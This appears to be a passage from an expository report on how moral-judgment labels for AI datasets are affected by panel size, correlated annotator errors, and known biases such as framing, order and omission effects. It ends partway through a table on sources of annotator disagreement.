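Researchers have at least five imperfect checks for moral verdicts, and each can detect different errors.

| Compare a verdict with | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict of a much larger panel | Idiosyncratic errors and unlucky samples | Errors that most of the larger panel shares |
| The verdict on a version that differs only in a feature judges call irrelevant | Effects of that feature, even if all judges share them | Errors that affect both versions equally |
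| The same judge's verdict after information and reflection | Slips, haste and missing facts | Errors that survive reflection |
| Later moral consensus on a past question | Errors shared by a whole society | Errors that the later society still makes |
| The answer to a factual sub-question | Mistaken beliefs about what happened or will happen | Mistakes about what matters morally |

A larger panel is the easiest check to interpret. If 60% of a pool would call an act wrong, the majority of a random five-person panel will call it acceptable 32% of the time, while the majority of a 501-person panel almost never will. But if the pool's 60% are mistaken, the larger panel is almost certain to be mistaken too. Recruiting from a different population can reveal an error peculiar to the first pool, though a disagreement between the two groups may only reflect different customs.

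Changing a morally irrelevant feature of a case can reveal errors that annotators share, even if nobody knows the correct verdict. Suppose 80% of annotators condemn a family for holding a loud party, but only 45% do so when the family has a different surname. If the annotators agree that surnames don't matter, at least one of the two majority labels must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. If the label changes in 20% of such pairs, at least 10% of the labels in the test are wrong. Researchers should show the two versions to separate random groups, because annotators who see both may make their answers match. The test relies on annotators to say which features are irrelevant. In a society where most people think caste is morally relevant, most annotators probably wouldn't count a change of verdict between castes as an error.

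Asking judges to reconsider holds them to their own standards. An annotator who misread "5 a.m." as "5 p.m." will probably correct herself, and so may one who learns that the neighbour works nights. But a changed verdict isn't always a better one. The new information may be one-sided, or the annotator may guess which answer the researcher wants and give it. Someone who has defended a prejudice for years may also have more arguments for it after an hour's reflection.

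Later consensus can expose errors that no survey of the time would have found, such as the acceptance of slavery. To test for such errors, researchers need verdicts recorded in the past, since people today already know how the debate ended. The test assumes that the later view is better, which Schamberger's example of immigration policy gives some reason to doubt. It also takes too long for a dataset that developers need this year.

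Factual sub-questions are the most like guessing the ox's weight, because their answers can be measured. If a sound meter shows that a blender is audible next door, an annotator who thought it wasn't is mistaken. But getting the facts right doesn't show that someone's moral judgment is sound. Williams discusses a study by William Berger and Adam Sales, who estimate that since 1980 American voters have more often than not chosen the presidential candidate who was better for economic growth. Williams argues that even if this is true, the better candidate for growth may not be the more just one.

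Using the checks together can catch errors that some of them miss. For example, a larger panel would confirm the label "wrong" for the loud party, but changing the surname would cast doubt on it. Researchers could then measure the noise and ask annotators to compare both versions and reconsider. Even so, a prejudice could pass most of these checks if the judges had all the facts right, considered the prejudice relevant, kept it after reflection and shared it with the wider population. A later generation might be the first to recognise it as a mistake.

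## What happens to errors that most judges share?

If most annotators share a prejudice, averaging their ratings leaves its effect on the label unchanged, and counting their votes can increase it. The harm depends on the size of the shared error and how many cases it affects.

### Averages of ratings

Suppose *n* annotators rate how bad an act is, and each rating misses the reference standard by *b* + *e*, where *b* is the shared error and *e* is the annotator's idiosyncratic error, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The average rating then misses by *b* + *ē*, where *ē* is the mean of the individual errors, and the square of this is *b*² + 2*bē* + *ē*². The middle term is zero on average. If the individual errors are independent, the last term is σ²/*n* on average, because averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*. So

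expected squared error = *b*² + σ²/*n*

If annotators are too lenient by 0.5 points and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error of their average rating is 1.25 for one annotator, 0.45 for five and 0.26 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25 however many annotators are added.

Adding annotators with the opposite bias can remove this floor. If half of a ten-person panel is too lenient by 0.5 and the other half too harsh by 0.5, the biases cancel and the expected squared error is only 0.1. But without a reference standard, a developer can see only that the two groups are a point apart, not that the correct answer lies halfway between them.

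A shared bias can also change direction from case to case. If annotators are too lenient by 0.5 on half the cases and too harsh by 0.5 on the rest, even a huge panel's label is off by 0.5 on every case. These errors cancel in the average across the dataset, so checking that average would not reveal them.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

A bias that changes direction makes errors correlated, because one annotator's leniency on a case suggests that the others were lenient too. Let *r* now stand for the correlation between any two judges' errors (not the reference score, as it did earlier), and let *v* be the variance of each judge's error. To get the variance of the panel's average, we add up *n* variances of *v* each and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv* each, then divide by *n*²:

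variance of the average = *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*

The average of *m* independent judges would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, ten judges count as 3.6 and a hundred count as 4.8. No panel can exceed 1/*r*, which is 5.

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
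|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With the bias of 0.5 that changes direction, each judge's error has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The shared part is a fifth of that, so *r* = 0.2. A hundred judges then count as 4.8 independent ones, and their average error has a variance of 1.25/4.8 = 0.26, the same figure as before.

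Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the hundredth judge adds about 0.002 of an independent judge. A developer would do better with ten annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 than with a hundred at 0.2.

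The effective number does not reflect any bias that is the same on every case, because correlation measures only how errors vary together around their average. If a hundred annotators were all too lenient by 0.5 on every case and their errors were otherwise independent, *r* would be zero and the effective number would be a hundred, but their average would still be too lenient.

The formula is also exact only for averages. For votes, Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, points out that competence and pairwise correlations don't determine how often the majority is right. For example, two panels could each have three judges with competence 0.6 and a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. In the first panel, all three judges are right on 40.8% of cases, only one is right on 57.6%, and none on 1.6%, so the majority is right 40.8% of the time. In the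 second, all three are right on 21.6% of cases, exactly two on 57.6%, and none on 20.8%, so the majority is right 79.2% of the time.

One model Kaniovski studies assumes that the judges' errors have no correlations beyond those between pairs. In that model, the majority of the three judges is right 61.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% if they were independent. If the correlation rises to 0.5, the majority is right 57.6% of the time, less often than a single judge, even though the three would count as 1.5 independent judges under the formula.

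### When the majority votes for the bias

Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of cases, but a common bias lowers this to 0.3 on the other 20%. Each judge is then right on average in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of all cases. If the judges' remaining errors are independent, larger panels do better overall but worse on the biased cases.

| Panel size | Right on unbiased cases | Right on biased cases | Right overall |
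|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% |

In a dataset of 1,000 cases with one verdict each, about 380 labels would be wrong, 240 of them on the unbiased cases and 140 on the 200 biased ones. The majority vote of a very large panel would get only the 200 biased cases wrong, but that includes about 60 that single verdicts would have labeled correctly.

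The majority still beats the typical judge as long as fewer than half the cases are biased in this way. Let *s* be the share of biased cases, *a* a judge's accuracy on the unbiased ones, and *P* the majority's accuracy on them. On biased cases, these accuracies become 1 − *a* and 1 − *P*. Subtracting the judge's overall accuracy from the majority's gives

(1 − 2*s*)(*P* − *a*)

Since *P* is larger than *a* whenever *a* is between one half and 1, the difference is positive if *s* is below one half. With 20% of cases biased, a very large panel gains 18 percentage points (0.6 × 0.3). If 60% were biased, the typical judge would be right on 46% of cases and a very large panel on 40%.

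This result depends on judges' competence being as far below one half on biased cases as it is above one half on the others. Otherwise a large panel can do worse than a single judge even if few cases are biased, as in the earlier example with competences of 0.99 and 0.49. If judges are right with probability 0.95 on the 80% of cases that are unbiased and 0.45 on the other 20%, the typical judge is right 85% of the time. A panel of five is right 88% of the time, but a panel of 101 is right only 83% of the time, and a very large panel 80%.

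### Large crowds can be fallible and still beat small ones

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that larger panels never do worse if judges find cases easy more often than difficult. More precisely, with common causes held fixed, competence on a case must be at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as below it by the same amount. The example with 0.7 and 0.3 meets this condition because 0.7 is more common. The example with 0.95 and 0.45 does not, because competence is 0.45 on a fifth of cases and never 0.55.

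Under the formula for adding two judges to a panel, the gain in reliability on a case with competence 0.7 exactly equals the loss on a case with competence 0.3. The same is true of any two competences equally far above and below one half. So if every difficult case has an easy counterpart that is at least as common, the gains at least offset the losses.

As the panel grows, the share of cases it gets right approaches the share on which a judge is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which a judge is equally likely to be either. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, a judge's probability of being right is 1 on 10% of cases, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. A typical judge is right on 57% of cases, a panel of five on about 60%, and a very large panel on 65%.

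The theorem also assumes that no vote influences another and that all judges are equally competent on a given case. Drawing each panel at random from one pool makes the second assumption reasonable, but nothing guarantees that easy cases outnumber difficult ones.

Large panels benefit most when judges' competence rises above one half on cases where it was below. Suppose clearer descriptions raise competence from 0.3 to 0.55 on half of the biased cases in the 80/20 example. The typical judge's accuracy rises only from 62% to 64.5%, but the ceiling for a very large panel rises from 80% to 90%. Raising competence on the unbiased cases from 0.7 to 0.9 would help the typical judge much more but leave the ceiling at 80%.

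### Other theorems for correlated judges

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem extends one that Krishna Ladha published in 1993. Ladha assumed that judges are interchangeable, so the probability of a pattern of right and wrong verdicts depends only on how many judges are right. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an unlimited supply of such judges behaves as if a competence (a probability of being right) were drawn at random for each case, and every judge then voted independently with that competence.

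Ladha concluded that a majority is more reliable than a single judge if these competences all lie above one half, or if their mean is above one half and they follow either a symmetric single-peaked curve or a beta distribution (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1). Dietrich and Spiekermann show that all three patterns meet their own, weaker condition, and that reliability then also increases with the size of the panel. They correct one detail of Ladha's result, since a majority can't be more reliable than judges who are always right. Their theorem also covers the 80/20 example, which fits none of Ladha's patterns.

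Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, prove that a majority of interchangeable judges approaches certainty of being right only if competence is above one half with probability 1. An average above one half isn't enough. In the 80/20 example, the average is 0.62, but the biased cases keep the majority's accuracy at 80%.

Such a ceiling can occur even when the correlation between judges is weak. Peleg and Zamir calculate that the covariance between two interchangeable judges equals the variance of competence across cases, which here is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.0256. Dividing by the variance of a single verdict, 0.62 × 0.38, gives a correlation of only 0.11. By the formula for averages, a panel of any size would be worth at most about nine independent judges. Nine independent judges with competence 0.62 would be right about 77% of the time,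 so in this example the effective number roughly predicts how accurate a vote can be.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives conditions under which large groups approach the correct answer despite some correlation. His theorem covers averages and medians as well as majority votes and votes among several options. It makes three assumptions:

- Each judge's vote must point to the correct answer on average.
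- The average variance of the judges' errors must grow more slowly than the group.
- The average covariance between different judges' errors must shrink toward zero as the group grows.

For votes between two options, Ladha had proved a very similar result in 1992.

Pivato's third condition allows strong correlation within small groups. Suppose 1,000 annotators come from 100 groups of ten friends, with a correlation of 0.2 between friends' errors and none between strangers'. Each group is equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, so the whole panel is equivalent to about 357. If the correlation were 0.2 between all 1,000 annotators, the panel would be equivalent to fewer than five. A custom that influences the whole pool correlates errors across the entire panel, and recruiting more people from that pool doesn't reduce the average covariance.

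Negative correlation between judges' errors helps because one judge's error tends to offset another's. Pivato argues that no amount of it is too much, and recommends exposing voters to diverse information and opposing opinions. He adds that opposing factions may not help if the members of each faction share the same errors.

The majority of a large panel can be almost certain to be right even if Pivato's condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each judge copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the leader is right 70% of the time, and so is each judge who doesn't copy. If judges copy 20% of the time, each is right with probability 0.76 when the leader is right and 0.56 when the leader is wrong. The average covariance between judges doesn't approach zero as the panel grows, but each judge is more likely than not to be right in both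 cases, so the majority of a very large panel is almost always right.

If judges copy 40% of the time, their competence drops to 0.42 when the leader is wrong. The majority of a very large group then always repeats the leader's verdict and is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single judge. With these numbers, the majority starts repeating the leader's mistakes once judges copy more than about 29% of the time. The annotators who corrected Delphi's answers all saw the same machine answer first, so it may have acted as their leader. How often they deferred to it would determine whether adding more annotators could correct its mistakes.

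### Why near-unanimous labels can be wrong

The covariance in Pivato's theorem is between errors, but developers see only votes. As with the 98% majority that Williams discusses, the count doesn't show whether the majority is right. In the 80/20 example, a panel of 100 splits about 70 to 30 whether or not the case is biased, but the majority is right only when it isn't. Suppose that "wrong" and "acceptable" are correct equally often, and that the bias affects both equally. A 3–2 majority of five annotators is then right 62% of the time, and a 5–0 majority 79%. If the annotators had the same average competence but independent errors, a 5–0 majority would be right 92% of the time. With the shared bias, no margin makes a label more than 80% likely to be correct.

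Unanimous labels can even be less accurate than split ones if the bias misleads annotators more reliably than they judge ordinary cases correctly. Suppose competence is still 0.7 on the unbiased 80% of cases but only 0.05 on the biased 20%. Five annotators then agree unanimously on about 17% of the unbiased cases and 77% of the biased ones. Unanimous labels are right only 46% of the time, while labels from split votes are right 76% of the time. A developer who kept only the unanimous cases to get a cleaner dataset would discard most of the correct labels and keep most of the shared errors. Biases this strong may be rare, but a high agreement rate can't rule them out.

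To tell an easy case from a shared error, developers need evidence from outside the panel, such as verdicts from people who aren't misled by the same influence. Suppose a second pool of judges is also biased on 20% of cases, independently of the first. Very large panels from the two pools would agree on 68% of cases and be right on 94% of those. The other 32% would be worth a closer look. If both pools had the same bias on the same cases, they would agree on every case and still be right on only 80%. This may happen with moral biases common to whole populations, or with AI models whose errors are correlated.

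## Which biases in moral judgment are shared across whole populations?

A vote preserves the errors that most annotators make, so developers need to know which errors those are. Even without an answer key, they can look for verdicts that change with a feature the judges consider irrelevant, like the surname in the loud-party case. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) use the same test in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They argue that psychology can't establish which moral judgments are true, but it can show that a way of forming them is unreliable.

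The clearest examples of irrelevant features are the order in which people read cases and the words used to describe them. Hardly anyone thinks an act becomes worse because they have just read about a different one.

### The order of the cases

In the *trolley problem*, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. A third version, Drop, replaces the push with a lever that drops the person onto the track.

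In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave Switch and one of the other two versions, in random order, to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average rating for diverting the train was 3.2, on the good side of neutral, among people who read Switch first, and 4.2, on the bad side, among those who read it second. The averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations (*d* = 0.62). Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

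The order of the versions influenced the philosophers about as much as everyone else, although the study was large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both versions the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half, but the order influenced them just as much.

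*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) had already found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. It also suggested that order can change which principles philosophers accept. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, but only 46% after reading Push first. The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, with 59% endorsing the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The effect on verdicts is therefore much better established than the effect on principles.

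*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* interprets order effects more charitably, as a normal part of how people sort things into categories. The first case makes some features of the second more noticeable. For example, reading Push first might remind people that diverting the train in Switch also kills someone, which is relevant. That may well explain the shift, but a developer who needs one label for Switch still gets different answers from two panels that read the same description of it if only one of them read Push first.

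### The words that describe a case

Participants in the 2015 study also chose between two rescue programmes for a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", though the numbers were equivalent. A similar pair of scenarios involved a nuclear accident. Across both pairs, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the first scenario they read was worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when it was worded in terms of people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

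The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two descriptions are not equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention this explanation but doubt it. If it were right, the wording should influence answers to the second scenario as much as the first. Instead, answers to the second scenario moved toward the answers other participants gave to the opposite wording. The effect was also no smaller among experts familiar with the puzzle.

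McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to see how large such wording effects usually are. When different groups read the positive and negative versions, the average effect was *d* = 0.50. Many small studies seemed to be missing from the literature, probably because researchers and journals favour striking results. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. At 0.50, the average member of one group gives a higher rating than about 69% of the other group, compared with about 59% at 0.22.

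Even the corrected estimate may be too high for everyday cases. In the comparison of scenario types, 207 of the 243 effects came from the original disease problem or close variants. The variants alone had an average effect of 0.53, but the variants and other kinds of case together averaged 0.46, which suggests that the effect was weaker in the 36 results from other kinds of case.

A wording that sways laypeople may have less effect on experts. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. The question mentioned either saving the five or killing the fisherman. The choice of wording significantly influenced laypeople but not philosophers, whereas a version of the disease problem influenced both groups. Across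 all five scenarios, however, the difference between philosophers and laypeople was not statistically significant.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found that people give slightly more utilitarian answers in a foreign language, by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 in dilemmas about harming someone directly, but only 0.12 for everyday moral judgments, which they count as no effect. A dataset of everyday judgments is therefore probably less vulnerable to this bias than a dataset of dilemmas about direct harm.

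Some reported biases turn out to be weak or absent when studied more closely. Some early evidence suggested that a disgusting smell or taste makes people judge others more harshly. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an effect of only *d* = 0.11, which disappeared after a correction for publication bias. Developers therefore don't need to worry much about disgusting smells biasing their annotators' judgments.

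### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

People tend to judge causing harm more severely than letting it happen. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, but the word "bias" implies that the tendency is a mistake.

In a classic scenario, a tennis player called John knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, the opponent orders the dressing himself and John says nothing. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, gave 313 Americans this story and another about a witness to a car accident. Each participant judged only one version of each story. On average, they rated the harmful act 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations more immoral than the harmful omission. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) found an average difference of 0.45 standard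 deviations across 21 samples, but the plausible range was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there was some sign of publication bias.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is a mistake to judge doing harm as worse than allowing it. Consequentialists hold that doing harm is no worse, and almost all their opponents disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. If the consequentialists are right, killing a patient is no worse than allowing the patient to die in otherwise similar circumstances, and most annotators make the same mistake about many such cases. If the consequentialists are wrong, the annotators are responding to a morally relevant difference, and a developer who "corrected" their labels would make the labels worse.

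The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because participants also thought John's recommendation was more intentional than his silence and more clearly the cause of the harm. Most people consider intentions and causes relevant. To isolate the distinction between acts and omissions, researchers would need versions that people regard as equally intentional and equally causal. They would then have to ask people whether the remaining difference should matter, and many would probably say yes. If so, relying on that difference would not count as an error under the test of irrelevant features, even if a consequentialist would call it one.

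### Numbers of victims and single victims

*Scope insensitivity* means giving too little weight to the size of a harm. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Since the number of birds grew a hundredfold, respondents can hardly have been valuing each bird. But they may have been expressing support for protecting birds in general, and the survey asked for an amount of money rather than a moral judgment.

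People pay more attention to numbers when they can compare them. If one annotator judges a factory that poisons 20 people and another judges a factory that poisons 2,000, both might answer "very wrong". An annotator who sees both cases can easily tell which is worse. Labels collected one case at a time may therefore not reflect differences in scale that the same annotators would recognise in a direct comparison.

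Evidence is mixed for the related claim that people care more about one identified victim than about many anonymous ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, found that people who read about a hungry girl named Rokia gave more than twice as much as people who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans. But Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 effects in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated part of the Rokia study with about 1,000 participants, using hypothetical donations, and found no effect.

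Even a reliable effect might not show a moral error. Someone can feel more sympathy for Rokia while judging that it would be better to help a thousand other children. Labels of how much people would give are therefore weaker evidence of biased judgment than labels of which choice they think is right.

### Blame for bad luck

Suppose two people drive home equally drunk and equally reckless. One hits a tree and the other kills a girl, and the difference is only luck. Many philosophers would say they are equally to blame. Others think we are responsible for what we actually cause, including results we couldn't control.

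Annotators' answers depend on how researchers ask. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No Luck for Moral Luck*, found that when people judged a lucky person and an unlucky one side by side, the large majority considered them equally blameworthy. When separate groups judged the two cases, they blamed the unlucky person more. People who saw the bad outcome also tended to think it had been more likely, and therefore that the person had been more negligent.

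Many annotators therefore make an error by their own standards when they judge such cases separately. Part of the error is misjudging the risk, which a developer might reduce by stating the probability of harm in the description. Kneer and Machery found that outcomes affected judgments of punishment more than judgments of blame, so labels may be more biased when annotators are asked "How much should this person be punished?" than when they are asked "Is this person to blame?"

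### One's own group and one's own species

People generally treat members of their own group better than outsiders. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 effects from experiments in which people could cooperate at a cost to themselves. Participants favoured their own group by an average of 0.32 standard deviations.

Some favouritism is defensible. Most people would think less of parents who spent no more on their own children than on strangers. It is much harder to defend an annotator who judges the same theft more leniently when the thief supports her political party. Swapping the party in the description can reveal this error, provided that annotators agree that party shouldn't matter. A panel drawn evenly from both parties could cancel much of the error, but only if the two groups favour different parties. When citizens judge how their country treats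 foreigners, the panel may have no opposing group to offset a bias towards their own country.

Discounting animals is harder to test, because most people think species matters. In *Children Prioritize Humans over Animals Less than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked children aged five to nine and adults whether to save humans or animals. Almost all the adults chose one human over a hundred dogs or pigs, but children often chose several dogs over one human. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people acquire the strong preference for humans from their society as they grow up.

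This doesn't prove that the adults are wrong, because children might not yet understand what makes human lives valuable. But if adults do give animals too little weight, a panel of adults will almost never reveal it. Animals can't serve as annotators, so the usual remedy of adding people with the opposite interest isn't available.

### Which tendencies are local?

Recruiting annotators from more countries helps only with errors that those countries don't share. The largest collection of cross-cultural moral choices comes from an online game in which players chose whom an out-of-control self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million of these decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Overall, players strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

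These preferences varied in strength. Players in a group of mostly Asian countries cared less about sparing the young, for example, and players in a group that included much of Latin America had a weaker preference for humans over pets. All the players were volunteers with internet access, and many were young men, so the game can't show what whole populations think.

*Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (Awad et al., 2020) found a similar mixture in responses to three versions of the trolley problem. It compared Switch, Push and a version in which the side track loops back, so that the death of the person on it is what saves the five. In every country, people accepted Switch most readily, then the loop version, then Push. But the share who accepted each sacrifice varied greatly between countries. The majority label could therefore differ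 from one country to another even though the ranking is the same.

Small communities can depart further from the pattern. In *Mayan morality*, Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) presented dilemmas in Tseltal to a rural Maya population. The participants judged harm as a means to a good end more harshly than harm as a side effect, as people in large industrial societies do, but unlike those people, they did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions. More educated and less rural Maya did make that distinction. According to a British Psychological Society summary, the researchers suspect that close social ties and the obligations they bring make it less excusable to stand by.

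Societies also differ in how much intentions affect their moral judgments. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) compared eight small-scale societies with two Western communities in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*. People in all ten took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account, but to very different extents. An American panel may therefore treat an accident as an obvious excuse when people elsewhere would not.

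Even a local bias can persist in a wider pool. Suppose it is a mistake to distinguish acts from omissions, and one group rates harmful omissions one point too leniently while another rates them correctly. If half the annotators come from each group, the average is still half a point too lenient. To cancel the error completely, the developers would need people who are too harsh on omissions. In a majority vote, adding the second group might not change the result. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second call an omission acceptable, 60% of the combined pool do, and a large panel drawn from it will almost always vote "acceptable".

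The developers must also know which group is mistaken. If the distinction between acts and omissions is sound, adding people who ignore it will make the labels worse. The Maya study shows that the distinction isn't universal, but that alone is not evidence against it.

### What earlier generations agreed on

Slavery shows how long a shared moral error can last. Even a philosopher as careful as Aristotle defended it. More recently, the share of Americans who told Gallup pollsters that they approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. In a random group of five Americans in 1958, a majority would have approved about six times in 10,000.

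If today's view is correct, that panel was almost certain to be wrong, and its members would have had little reason to doubt themselves. Randomising the wording would hardly have helped. A conventionalist might object that the panel was right by the norms of 1958, but many people at the time argued that those norms conflicted with equality, a principle that most Americans claimed to accept.

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that we are probably guilty of serious wrongs that we don't recognise. One of his two arguments is inductive. Almost every past society did something terrible that most of its members considered acceptable, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were an exception.

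Williams's second argument is meant to work even if we have learned from those mistakes. A society can go badly wrong in many ways, such as by being mistaken about who counts morally, what makes a life go well, what people owe one another, or which risks are acceptable. To avoid catastrophe, it must get all of these questions right enough. If there were ten independent ways to go wrong, each with a probability of 7%, the chance of at least one serious error would be about 52%.

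The numbers are only illustrative, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. A society that thinks carefully about who counts may also think carefully about risk, which would make the probability of at least one error lower than 52%, though no lower than 7%. The argument is a good reason not to treat a near-unanimous label as proof, but a developer can't use it to identify which current practice is the catastrophe or which labels to change.

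### Varying the wording and order

Developers can reduce the effects of order and wording without knowing the correct answer. They can write several equivalent versions of each case and assign them to annotators at random. They can also shuffle the order of the cases for each annotator. Researchers call a design *counterbalanced* when equal numbers of people see each version or order.

Assigning different wordings to annotators at random turns an error shared by all annotators into one that varies between them. If one wording makes ratings too high and another makes them equally too low, the errors tend to cancel, just as they do when lenient and harsh annotators are mixed.

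The rescue programmes are an example of how the method affects a vote. The table is based on the answers of academics who weren't philosophers, on the assumption that annotators answer independently once they have a version.

| What annotators read | One annotator chooses the gamble | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many will "die" | 83% | 96% | almost 100% |
| How many will "be saved" | 43% | 37% | 8% |
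| One of the two, at random | 63% | 73% | above 99% |

When every annotator sees the same wording, a larger panel widens the gap between the two wordings, from 40 percentage points for one annotator to about 92 for a panel of 101. Randomizing the wording removes the developer's accidental influence on the result, but it doesn't show that the gamble is the right choice. The gamble wins because counting deaths pushes support for it further above 50% than counting survivors pushes it below.

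Random order has a similar weakness, because it can leave part of the error in the average. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only acts that people normally accept, and only when they come right after an act that people reject. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find small shifts for Push and Drop, but a much larger one for Switch. If half the annotators read Switch first, its average rating is 3.7, halfway between 3.2 and 4.2. If 3.2 is the correct rating, random order removes only half of the error. A developer could instead separate the related cases with unrelated ones, or give them to different annotators. Order effects matter for projects in which each worker judges hundreds of cases in a row.

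The order of facts within a case can also affect judgments. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* varied whether people learned about a person's intention or the outcome first, and found that later information had more influence (a recency effect). A description that always ends with the injury may therefore produce harsher labels than one that ends with "she didn't mean to". Developers can randomise this order too, provided that the versions contain the same facts.

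No rewording will remove a bias about the act itself. Annotators who give animals too little weight will do so whatever the order of presentation, and those who excuse harmful omissions will usually recognise and excuse one however a developer describes it. Rewording also won't remove a prejudice that a whole society accepts. For such errors, varying the wording at random can make the labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

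The method also increases visible disagreement, because the wording no longer sways all annotators in the same direction. In the table, 83% of annotators agree when everyone reads about deaths, but only 63% agree when the wording varies. The lower figure is the better measure of agreement, since shared wording inflates the higher one. Developers who record which version each annotator read can also measure how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

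## Is disagreement between moral annotators noise or information?

Two annotators can read the same description of a case and label it differently. If one of them misread it, outvoting her does no harm. If they have different values, the vote hides a real division in the population. A dataset that keeps only one label per case doesn't show which happened.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, trained annotators marked which moral concerns a tweet expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty. The slogan "no justice, no peace" received the unrelated label "degradation". *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) uses this as an example of mislabeling caused by error or ambiguity. It also shows how missing context can divide annotators, since they can't tell from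 the words alone who was protesting or why.

Annotators may also disagree because they read the question differently. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, participants rated drivers' conduct in traffic simulations twice, once for how acceptable it was to them personally and once for how acceptable it was for society. The personal ratings averaged 5.69 and the social ratings 5.18, and the two corresponded only moderately. They had corresponded closely in the paper's first study, so the ambiguity doesn't always matter. People can also disagree because they use the rating scale differently. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* lists shared scale use as one reason people's ratings of an image agree.

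Finally, annotators may have different values. One tweet in the corpus celebrated the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray, who was injured in police custody in Baltimore. According to Mokhberian and colleagues, annotators labeled the tweet differently depending on whether they supported the police.

| Source of disagreement | If the same person judges the case again | What else can reveal it |
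|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The odd answer usually disappears | Attention checks |
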